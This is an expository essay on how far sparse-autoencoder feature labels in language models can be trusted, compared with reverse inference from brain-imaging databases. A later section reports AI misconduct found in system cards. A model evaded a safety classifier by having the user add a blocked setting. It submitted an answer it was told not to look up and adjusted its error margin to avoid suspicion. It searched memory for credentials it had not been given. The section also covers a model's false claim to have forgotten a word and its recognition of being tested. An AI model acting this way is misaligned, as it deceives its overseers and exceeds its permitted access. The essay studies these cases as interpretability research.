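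Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the details of a task from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. Anyone who looked only for selective neurons would have missed that information. Researchers who use brain databases also have to choose a unit. Broca's area looked more or less selective for language depending on the size of the cube Poldrack used.

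### How catalogs differ from brain databases

| | Neurosynth (2018 database) | Neuronpedia's GPT-2 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 14,371 studies of different people | One model |
| Material | Whatever tasks the studies used | 24,576 passages of web text |
| Recorded activity | About 35 peaks per study | Every feature's value on every token |
| What has a label | The study | The feature |
| How to repeat a record | Scan more people | Run the model again |

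A brain database pools many small samples, so there is some reason to think its results apply to people in general, although averaging can blur areas that are distinct in each person. A feature catalog avoids this blurring but describes only one model. Feature 6 in GPT-2 small does not correspond to feature 6 in Gemma, and finding a similar feature there requires the kind of matching that Paulo and Belrose did between seeds.

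The recording behind a catalog also includes every feature's value on every token, so a value of zero means that the feature didn't fire. By comparison, a region missing from an article's table may still have been active. With a TopK autoencoder, a feature with a value of zero may still have responded, but just too weakly to be among the k largest. The published page shows only a summary of the recording, but anyone with the model, the autoencoder and the corpus can recover the rest.

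Researchers can also change one word in a passage and run the model again, but they can't change the stimulus in a past brain scan. The closer equivalent of a second brain-imaging study is training another autoencoder and checking whether the feature reappears, since getting the same numbers twice from the same autoencoder is not that kind of replication.

The more important difference for selectivity is that BrainMap and Neurosynth label experiments or studies, while feature catalogs label the features and not the passages. With the brain databases, a researcher can compare how often a region is active in pain studies and in other studies. In a feature catalog, the labeling model usually works from passages on which the feature fired strongly, so a researcher can't tell from the label "surnames" how many surnames in the corpus failed to activate the feature. Finding out requires labeling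 the passages too.

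## Estimating how selective a feature is

Once a researcher has labeled the passages as well as the features, every passage falls into one of four cells, as every study does in Neurosynth. The cells are defined by whether the concept is present and whether the feature fires. Precision, P(concept | fires), is the share of the feature's firings in which the concept is present. This is the posterior probability needed for reverse inference. Sensitivity, P(fires | concept), is the share of passages containing the concept on which the feature fires. Forward inference estimates this probability.

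Firing density plays the part of a region's base rate, because it is how often the feature fires whatever the text is about. Bayes' rule links the three:

precision = sensitivity × P(concept) / firing density

As with a brain region, a feature's high base rate limits what we can infer from its activity. If a feature fires on 1% of passages and the concept appears in 0.1%, at least 90% of the passages it fires on don't contain the concept, however convincing the feature's label is.

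The quantities have to use the same unit. Catalogs usually list firing density per token, but a feature has 128 chances to fire in a 128-token passage. The Gemma 3 feature for documentation links, which fires on 0.006% of tokens, could therefore fire in up to 0.8% of such passages. Similarly, a BrainMap experiment that reports many peaks has more chances to report one in a given region.

### A rare concept

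Suppose a concept occurs in one of every 10,000 passages, and a feature fires on 80% of those passages and on 0.1% of the rest. A million passages would divide up like this:

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Concept absent | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 0.1%, or 800, compared with about 2.3 for language and Broca's area. Yet only 80 of the 1,080 firings involve the concept, so the precision is 7.4%. A firing raises the odds that the concept is present from 1:9,999 to about 1:12.5, so the concept is still improbable.

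With an even prior like Neurosynth's, the posterior would be 99.9%. A researcher would get the same figure by testing the feature on 1,000 passages with the concept and 1,000 without, since it would fire on about 800 of those with the concept and one of those without. That figure is correct for a collection in which half the passages contain the concept. If one passage in 100 contained it, the precision would be 89%. For precision to reach even 50% at the original frequency, the feature would have to fire on at most about one in 12,500 of the passages without the concept.

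The choice of prior matters more here than for Neurosynth. "Pain" appears in about 3.5% of Neurosynth's studies, but many features respond to content hundreds of times rarer.

### Checking a feature against a formula

Measuring precision or sensitivity requires a way to decide whether a text contains the concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied features of a one-layer model and chose four concepts that a formula can recognize: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. For a string of text s, they calculated

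log [P(s | context) / P(s)]

The result is positive if the string is more probable in that context than in the training text as a whole. They estimated P(s) by multiplying the frequencies of the string's tokens. For P(s | DNA), they treated DNA as a random series of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. This gives "CAT" a probability of 1/64, far higher than its frequency in ordinary text, so a mention of a CAT scan could count as DNA. They avoided this by scoring at least two tokens at a time.

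For Arabic, the researchers used Bayes' rule, which reduces the ratio to P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). They could set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if the string contained only Arabic characters and to almost zero otherwise, because these characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character.

Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired. This share, the feature's precision, depended on how strongly the feature fired. The likelihood ratios below follow from the precision and the 0.13% base rate.

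| Firings included | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | about 260 |
| All | 81% | about 3,300 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

Even the weakest firings multiply the odds of Arabic by about 260, but Arabic is so rare in this dataset that three-quarters of those firings are still on other text.

The Arabic feature did less well on sensitivity. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different Arabic feature fired instead. When the model split a character into two tokens, the feature typically fired only on the last one. To capture both kinds of error in one number, Bricken and colleagues correlated the feature's activity with the formula's output over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.74 for Arabic, 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64.

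A low correlation can result from flaws in the formula. The base64 formula also matches hexadecimal numbers, which have a separate feature. When the DNA feature and its formula differed, the text was nearly always DNA that contained a space or punctuation. The team picked these features because they were easy to test, and no such formula exists for a concept like fantasy games.

### Rating the texts on which a feature fires

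For less clearly defined concepts, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 firings of each of four features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Opus rated how well the feature's label fitted each text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text that made the feature fire). The strongest firings consistently got high ratings, and the ratings fell as the firings weakened. The bridge feature fired weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

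*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the bridge feature's firings have nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples creates a false sense of security. This can be true despite the high ratings if strong firings are uncommon. For example, if 5% of firings are strong, and the label fits 98% of the strong firings and 20% of the weak ones, its overall precision is only 24%.

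Templeton and colleagues reasonably argued in their defense that the strongest activations affect the model's behavior most. They also noted that setting weak activations to zero can improve precision without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. But a label that holds only above a certain activation strength should include that threshold and the firing density above it. Raising the threshold also usually lowers sensitivity.

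The ratings can't be used to measure sensitivity, because the judge rates only texts on which the feature fired. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to measure it at scale, since it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. That is encouraging, but these sentences are directly about the bridge, so the check doesn't show whether the feature also fires on less direct references.

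### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Most large catalogs instead score a label by how well another language model can use it to predict when the feature fires. The earliest method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues developed for their GPT-2 XL catalog in 2023. The scoring model reads the label and a text and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for every token, without seeing the real activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Bills and colleagues used ten texts for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Bricken and colleagues instead used 60 short excerpts, half drawn from across the range of activation strengths, because a neuron that responds to several concepts can appear to respond to only one in its top examples.

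In 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two cheaper methods, which ask only whether a feature fires and not how strongly:

- **Detection:** the scoring model reads the label and a whole text, and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing:** the scoring model reads a text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. For a feature labeled "car brands", it should accept "She sold her Toyota in Texas" with "Toyota" marked and reject it with "Texas" marked.

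A label that names the right words but not the contexts in which they matter can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B cost an estimated $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

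For each feature, the main experiments used 100 texts on which it fired, ten from each tenth of its range of activations, and 100 on which it did not fire. Labels written from the strongest examples were good at ruling out texts on which the feature did not fire, but missed many on which it fired more weakly. Labels written from examples across the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

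Such a test measures precision better than sensitivity. The share of firing texts that the scoring model accepts is a direct estimate of precision, provided the texts represent all the feature's firings and the scoring model judges them correctly. Sensitivity also depends on how many silent texts fit the label, and silent texts far outnumber firing ones. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of texts, and the scoring model accepts 90 of 100 firing texts and two of 100 silent ones. Its accuracy on these 200 texts is 94%. But at the same rates, a million texts would include 900 that fit the label and make the feature fire, and about 20,000 that fit the label and don't, so the sensitivity would be about 4%.

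The scoring model might also have accepted the two silent texts by mistake. Even if it had accepted none of the 100, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, so a sample of this size can't distinguish a very sensitive feature from a very insensitive one. Many studies now report the AUC, which here is the probability that the scoring model ranks a firing text above a silent one. The AUC doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't account for how common each kind of text is.

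### Harder comparisons

Random silent texts are also an easy comparison set, because most have nothing in common with the firing texts and even a vague label can separate the two groups. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 firing texts and 50 random silent ones for each feature, and adds up to 50 silent texts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's.

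*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines labels that apply to many features. In one set of annotations, 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". Each could get a good detection score, although the label doesn't show how it differs from the other 100. The paper proposes finding the features that fire on texts most similar to those that activate the feature of interest, choosing pairs of texts that separate it from them, and checking whether the label fits the right text in each pair better. This tests selectivity against a stated comparison set, which much of the argument over pain and the dorsal anterior cingulate lacked.

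Some scores may barely depend on the label. In fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small, every firing example is a 17-token window with the strongest activation on the ninth token. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trained a small scoring model on such data without labels, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a label unless researchers compare it with the score a model can reach without the label. This doesn't show that the labels are bad or that rankings based on the scores are wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise concludes that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in scores.

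The judge's reliability can look better than it is for the same reason that accuracy can. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched human judgments 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between them was 0.74. If the feature was inactive on most of the texts, a judge could agree with people on nearly all of them and still make many mistakes on the few where it was active.

### Writing new texts to test a label

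In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the sensitivity and precision of labels from the GPT-2 XL catalog. They sampled 300 neurons from the 1,700 or so with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the catalog. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the label.

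The average sensitivity was 0.64 and the average precision was 0.50. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires.) The neuron labeled "reflexive pronouns" fired on "themselves" but did not fire on a sentence with "herself". It also fired on a sentence about twisting a doorknob. The labels tested were the best-scoring ones in the catalog, but any activation above zero counted as firing, so weak activations probably account for some of the errors.

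The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, averaged 0.56. Its correlation with the simulation score was −0.1, so among these neurons a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better label. Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest examples all contain "2000", as the label predicts. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will reveal the mistake. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron responds to only one of the two years in the label.

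Studies also use different metrics, so their scores aren't directly comparable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists some that report only precision or only recall, and others that use F1, AUC or a correlation.

A feature can fail such a test because its label is wrong or because it misses cases that it ought to catch. To separate the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left out the label:

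1. Collect 15 short excerpts on which the feature fires from two million tokens of text.
2. Have GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them.
3. Run the model on the new texts.
4. Count the share on which the feature fires.

They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 could have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on five or fewer of its ten texts about 3% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

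Flaws in the generated texts don't seem to explain why they failed to make an interpretable feature fire. People rated 79% of 62 such texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's other examples, compared with 83% of real excerpts.

These figures probably overstate sensitivity to the label. The new texts imitate ones that the feature already fires on, so they are less likely to include the kinds of text it always misses. Tian and colleagues also excluded about 79% of the features they sampled, because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the excerpt was shortened.

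Sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. This decline would not have shown up in label scores or in how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct the model's activity, because both generally improve with size.

### Features that split

A feature can have low sensitivity because a larger autoencoder can divide a concept among several features. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in an autoencoder with 512 features, three in one with 4,096, and many more in one with 16,384. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded ordinary text. If three features share a concept equally, each can have perfect precision but a sensitivity of only a third, so a researcher who looked up just one would miss most examples of the concept.

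*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) detects splitting by training a simple classifier on one feature, then two, then three, and counts the concept as split if adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, "starts with L" had split into a feature for capital L and one for lowercase l. Such splits are fairly harmless, because the labels make sense and a researcher can count the concept as present whenever any feature in the group fires.

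### Features that miss absorbed cases

Absorption is harder to notice. A feature seems to track a general concept but doesn't fire on some instances of it, because a narrower feature fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues studied this with first letters, since it is easy to check whether a word starts with S. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on most tokens starting with S and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead.

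The model still had the information that "short" starts with S. The "short" feature's decoder direction pointed slightly toward "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main feature's did. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of that direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing only the "starts with S" part of its direction had the same effect, since switching off the rest then made little difference.

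The training penalty on active features causes this. Representing "short" with separate features for the word and its first letter takes two active features. If the "short" feature also includes the "starts with S" direction, one active feature gives an equally good reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general concept was present 25% of the time and a narrower one 5% of the time. The autoencoder found both correctly when they were independent. But when the narrower concept occurred only together with the general one, the general feature stopped firing wherever the narrower concept was present. It therefore fired 20% of the time instead of 25%, with perfect precision and 80% sensitivity.

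In real models, Chanin and colleagues estimated

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that a probe classifies correctly

The probe is a classifier trained directly on the model's activity, which shows whether that activity contains the information. A token counts as absorbed if the probe gets its first letter right, every main feature for that letter is inactive, and one other feature both points partly in the probe's direction and has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This misses cases in which several features absorb the letter together, so the true rate is probably higher. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, and more often in larger ones and in those that allowed fewer active features per token. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in autoencoders with few active features, and low precision and high sensitivity in those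 with many, but no autoencoder did as well as the probe.

The penalty can also merge narrow concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although here the narrower features are the ones that disappear. Suppose k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present at once. Giving each its own feature incurs k penalties of size λ. A single "fruit" feature incurs one penalty, plus a reconstruction error of α² for each concept, where α is the size of what distinguishes it from fruit in general. The single feature is cheaper when λ + kα² is less than kλ, which means when the penalty exceeds

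λ_c = α² × k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α at 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested with artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value. If a labeler happened to see mostly apples among the merged feature's examples, the label "apple" would have high sensitivity but low precision.

*C²R* proposes a training method to reduce both splitting and absorption, and reports that the method had no significant effect on how well labels predicted firing. Label scores therefore seem a poor way to detect absorption in an autoencoder. Tian and colleagues likewise found a correlation of only 0.24 between a feature's label score and its sensitivity.

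## From a feature's label to a claim about what the model is doing

Suppose a feature fires on every text that concerns deception and on no others, so that the label "deception" has perfect precision and sensitivity. Its firing still wouldn't show that the model is deceiving anyone. A label can track a word in the text, a topic under discussion, or a process that the model is carrying out. These often occur together, but some texts separate them:

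| What the model is writing | The word "deception" appears | Deception is the topic | The model is deceiving someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions to Deception Island, in Antarctica | Yes | No | No |
| A summary of a novel about a con artist | No | Yes | No |
| A report of tests that it knows it never ran | No | No | Yes |

Firing would be good evidence of deceit only if the feature fired in cases like the false report and not in the other two. Catalogs contain few such cases, because most of their text comes from web pages written by people rather than by the model. Labels based on those pages therefore mostly describe words and topics.

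Neurosynth has a similar gap, since the word "pain" can appear in the abstract of a study in which no one felt pain. But most of the studies that Yarkoni and colleagues checked by hand tested pain or touch directly. A feature catalog is more like a database of scans from people reading articles about pain.

### Deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet found features for deception, secrecy, manipulation and "treacherous turns". The examples that most strongly activated the features for treacherous turns included prosecutors who go back on a deal and companies that add advertising once they dominate a market. The researchers warned against reading much into such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. They were equally cautious about the features that fired when people asked the model about itself, including ones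 for ghosts and for AI escaping human control, because a model might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had, which its design makes impossible. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. These results show that the model could have told the truth, but not that it meant to mislead. It may have written what a cooperative assistant would be expected to reply.

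### Steering deception features and asking about consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, based a much bolder argument on labels. They used Llama 3.3 70B features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", along with others for role-play. They told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. In each trial they steered two to four randomly chosen features by artificially suppressing or amplifying their activity. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification.

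They argued that if the model had been role-playing when it claimed to be conscious, amplifying these features should have made such claims more common. They suggested that it may instead be role-playing when it denies being conscious. They also steered the features while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% of the time with them amplified.

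The argument works only if the labels name processes, so that amplifying the features makes the model deceive or play a part. If the features represent deception as a topic, amplifying them could bring the theme of pretense into whatever the model writes. Some of the denials do contain this theme. One describes the model as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another describes its words as "a fabrication of awareness". The TruthfulQA result is also ambiguous because it compares suppression with amplification, not with the unsteered model. Amplification may have made the answers worse without suppression making them more honest.

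Berg and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The same steering produced no reports of experience when the model had first written about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, so suppression doesn't just make the model answer yes. If suppression switched off safety training in general, one would also expect more violent or sexual content, but there was no increase. Suppression could still weaken the training to deny being conscious, and they accept that they can't rule out some effect of this kind. They also note that a model could imitate human first-person writing without representing the imitation as role-play, in which case these features would reveal nothing about the imitation.

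Steering can also affect answers in ways that have little to do with a feature's label. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), steering made a model somewhat more likely to affirm unusual claims about its internal states. Without steering, the model always answered no when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With steering, it answered yes in up to 16% of cases. That is far below 96%, but it shows why the effects of steering a feature should be compared with those of steering unrelated features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison by steering randomly chosen groups with the same number of features as the group of interest.

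*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses random directions in the same way. Its deception directions came from the model's activity when it deceived on instruction and when it deceived unprompted. The next table shows how suppressing some of these directions changed the average fabrication score, which was 6.2 without steering.

| Direction suppressed | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
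|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception (taken from the prompt) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Spontaneous deception (taken from the response) | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Range for six random directions | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |

At the lowest strength, suppressing either deception direction reduced fabrication more than suppressing any random direction. At the highest strength, the effect of suppressing the instructed-deception direction was within the range for random directions, and suppressing the spontaneous-deception direction raised fabrication almost sixfold. The text was less coherent at that strength, but fabrication had already tripled at strength 1, where the text was still almost fully coherent. Suppressing a direction associated with deception therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more honest, although the argument about consciousness assumes that it does.

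### Features as evidence in system cards

Developers now use features to interpret what their models do in training and tests. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a search through training transcripts:

1. Choose concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and distress, and find features that respond to them.
2. Record each feature's maximum activation on every sampled transcript.
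3. Flag transcripts whose maximum is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts, and drop groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. Review the most worrying groups by hand.

The fourth step is to examine the transcripts to separate topics from processes, which can't be distinguished from the activations alone. This step is also essential for precision, because each feature will flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts whatever the model is doing.

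In one flagged case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training setup left it without the tool to do so. It emptied them instead, and a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it considered this plan. Anthropic took this to mean that the model represented the action as morally wrong. But the feature might also respond to content that often accompanies stories of wrongdoing, such as destroying someone's files.

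Anthropic was more careful about another case, in which a safety classifier had stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model planned to have the user add the setting later, and features for secrecy and policy violations fired although the text mentioned neither. The researchers also used a second model, which was trained to describe activations in words but can invent details. Its descriptions suggested that the first model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion of a check, but not a belief that evading it was wrong.

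The card's strongest case for deception relies less on features. The model came across an answer that it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error. It wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion also fired, but the reasoning was already good evidence of concealment. Features would add most when a model writes nothing revealing, which is also when their labels are hardest to check. No worrying feature had fired during the search that exposed the answer, which Anthropic took as a sign that the exposure was accidental. The strength of that evidence depends on the features' sensitivity.

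The card also reports signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. These appeared in 7.6% of its turns in behavioral audits, mostly without the model mentioning a test, compared with seven of about 2,700 turns in ordinary coding work at the company. The descriptions of the model's activity therefore distinguish audits from ordinary work, but the difference might be due to contrived or high-stakes material. An experiment on an earlier version provides evidence that the model acts on this information. Inhibiting directions related to being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on others, including deception.

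By June 2026, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware" when its actions are transgressive. "Aware" describes a process in the model, so this is a stronger claim than saying that features associated with transgression were active.

### Random networks and simpler detectors

A high label score does little to support such claims. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. They labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label picks out the right tokens. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, even though the random networks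 had learned nothing.

A random network still carries information about which token it received, and a feature that fires on a single token is easy to label. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random representation every time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found very little similarity between the features of a trained Pythia model and those of a randomized one. Training therefore changes the features, but the usual scores may not reflect the change. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data and found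 that they recovered only 9% of the true features.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features could be used to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Linear probes trained directly on the model's activity did better, which was one reason the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Harmful intent in a prompt is a property of the text, so it should be easier to detect than deceit by the model itself.

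*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares ordinary classifiers with feature-based ones on 113 classification tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from the ordinary classifiers alone and then from both kinds. Feature-based classifiers were chosen for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance. They also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some training labels were wrong.

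For some tasks, the best feature had a wrong label or seemed unrelated to the subject of the task:

| Task | What the best feature seemed to detect | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Identify places in Italy | "Names of researchers and scientific authors", according to its label | 0.989 |
| Identify headlines from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers | 0.78 |
| Distinguish AI text from human text | Periods and other punctuation | 0.82 |

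The Italy feature's label was wrong, and the feature did respond to Italian subjects. The punctuation feature distinguished the AI texts because they ended in a period more often in that dataset. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. The feature tracked particular English words rather than the topic its label seems to name.

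### What intervention adds

Switching a feature off or amplifying it can show whether the model uses it, which the feature's activity alone cannot. In Anthropic's 2024 study, Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Switching off the features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers had some of the largest effects on the answer, "Sacramento", although they ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers admitted partly cherry-picking the example, but it shows that a deception feature could be strongly active and have little influence on what a model does.

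Even a large effect doesn't show which process a feature serves. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, as one would expect if the feature helped to plan the search. But amplifying the feature also reduced it, because the model then refused to continue. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased misbehavior and stronger amplification led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong. If so, the same activity could lead the model toward the action or away from it.

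Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with lesions and stimulation. These methods have shown that face-selective neurons contribute to recognizing faces but, as Hu and colleagues point out, not what the neurons compute. The size of an effect can also mislead. Temporarily silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so it can make the region look more essential than it is.

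It is the opposite mistake to conclude from a small effect that the removed parts did nothing. When researchers remove some of a language model's attention heads, later components partly compensate. Switching off one feature may likewise change little if a concept has split across three. Experiments on movement planning in mice show how to test for such backup. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both hemispheres, it didn't recover before the mouse had to respond.

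Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform and testing predictions that follow from it. For instance, suppressing a feature that helps a model deceive should make the model lie less without making it worse at summarizing a crime novel. Suppressing a feature that represents deception as a topic should make the summary worse and might not affect how often the model lies.

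### Labels as hypotheses

Defenders of feature research can reply that nobody should treat a label as a finding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. A label belongs to the second stage. Treating a label as a hypothesis is the weak use of reverse inference. This is a good defense of Anthropic's search through training transcripts, where features only select what people should read, but a poor one of any report that goes straight from a label to what a model knew or intended.

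Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, likewise argue that features are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They think this explains why features can disappoint as detectors and still be useful. One of the results from Kantamneni and colleagues fits this view. A feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text kept firing on sentences that a standard dataset listed as grammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority disagreed with about a quarter of its answers. (An ordinary classifier turned out to reveal the same errors.)

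Anyone can check a sentence's grammar without knowing which features fired. To test a deception label in the same way, researchers need cases where they know independently whether the model was deceiving, for example because they trained it to lie about particular facts.

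## Which tasks and which texts are sampled

The word "memory" appears in about 16% of the studies in Neurosynth and the word "fear" in about 2%, according to Yarkoni. These figures reflect what neuroscientists study. Anyone who uses them as priors to interpret a new scan is wrongly assuming that they also reflect how often people remember things or feel afraid. The same mistake is possible with a feature catalog, because its firing densities are usually measured on web pages. A feature that fires on one web page in 1,000 might fire on one customer complaint in ten.

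### Popular topics

With Neurosynth's frequencies as priors, a study is eight times as likely to concern memory as fear before its activation peaks are considered. Yarkoni found no voxel where activity raised the probability of "fear" above 5%. An even prior removes this disadvantage for less-studied topics, but popularity still affects the likelihood ratio, because the ratio for fear compares studies of fear with all other studies, and popular topics make up more of those.

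Suppose a region is active in 20% of fear studies, 16% of pain studies and 4% of memory studies, and a database covers only these topics. If 95% of the studies that don't concern fear concern memory, then

P(active | no fear) = 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.046

and the likelihood ratio for fear is 0.20 / 0.046, or 4.3. If half of them concern memory and half concern pain, P(active | no fear) is 0.10 and the ratio is 2. The region behaves identically in both databases, but it looks twice as selective for fear in the one with little pain research.

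### Tasks, participants and journals

Some activities are missing from every fMRI database because people can't do them in a scanner. Participants lie in a narrow tube and have to keep their heads still, so they can't walk, cook or talk to someone face to face. Experimenters use substitutes, such as finger movements for action and unpleasant photographs or mild shocks for danger. A region that looks selective for fear in a database may be selective only for the kinds of fear that experimenters can produce in a laboratory.

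The volunteers aren't typical either. Most are healthy adults who live near a research university, and laboratories turn away people with certain metal implants or a strong fear of enclosed spaces. This matters most for regions whose selectivity depends on experience. For example, a region that responds selectively to written words in literate adults won't do so in people who never learned to read.

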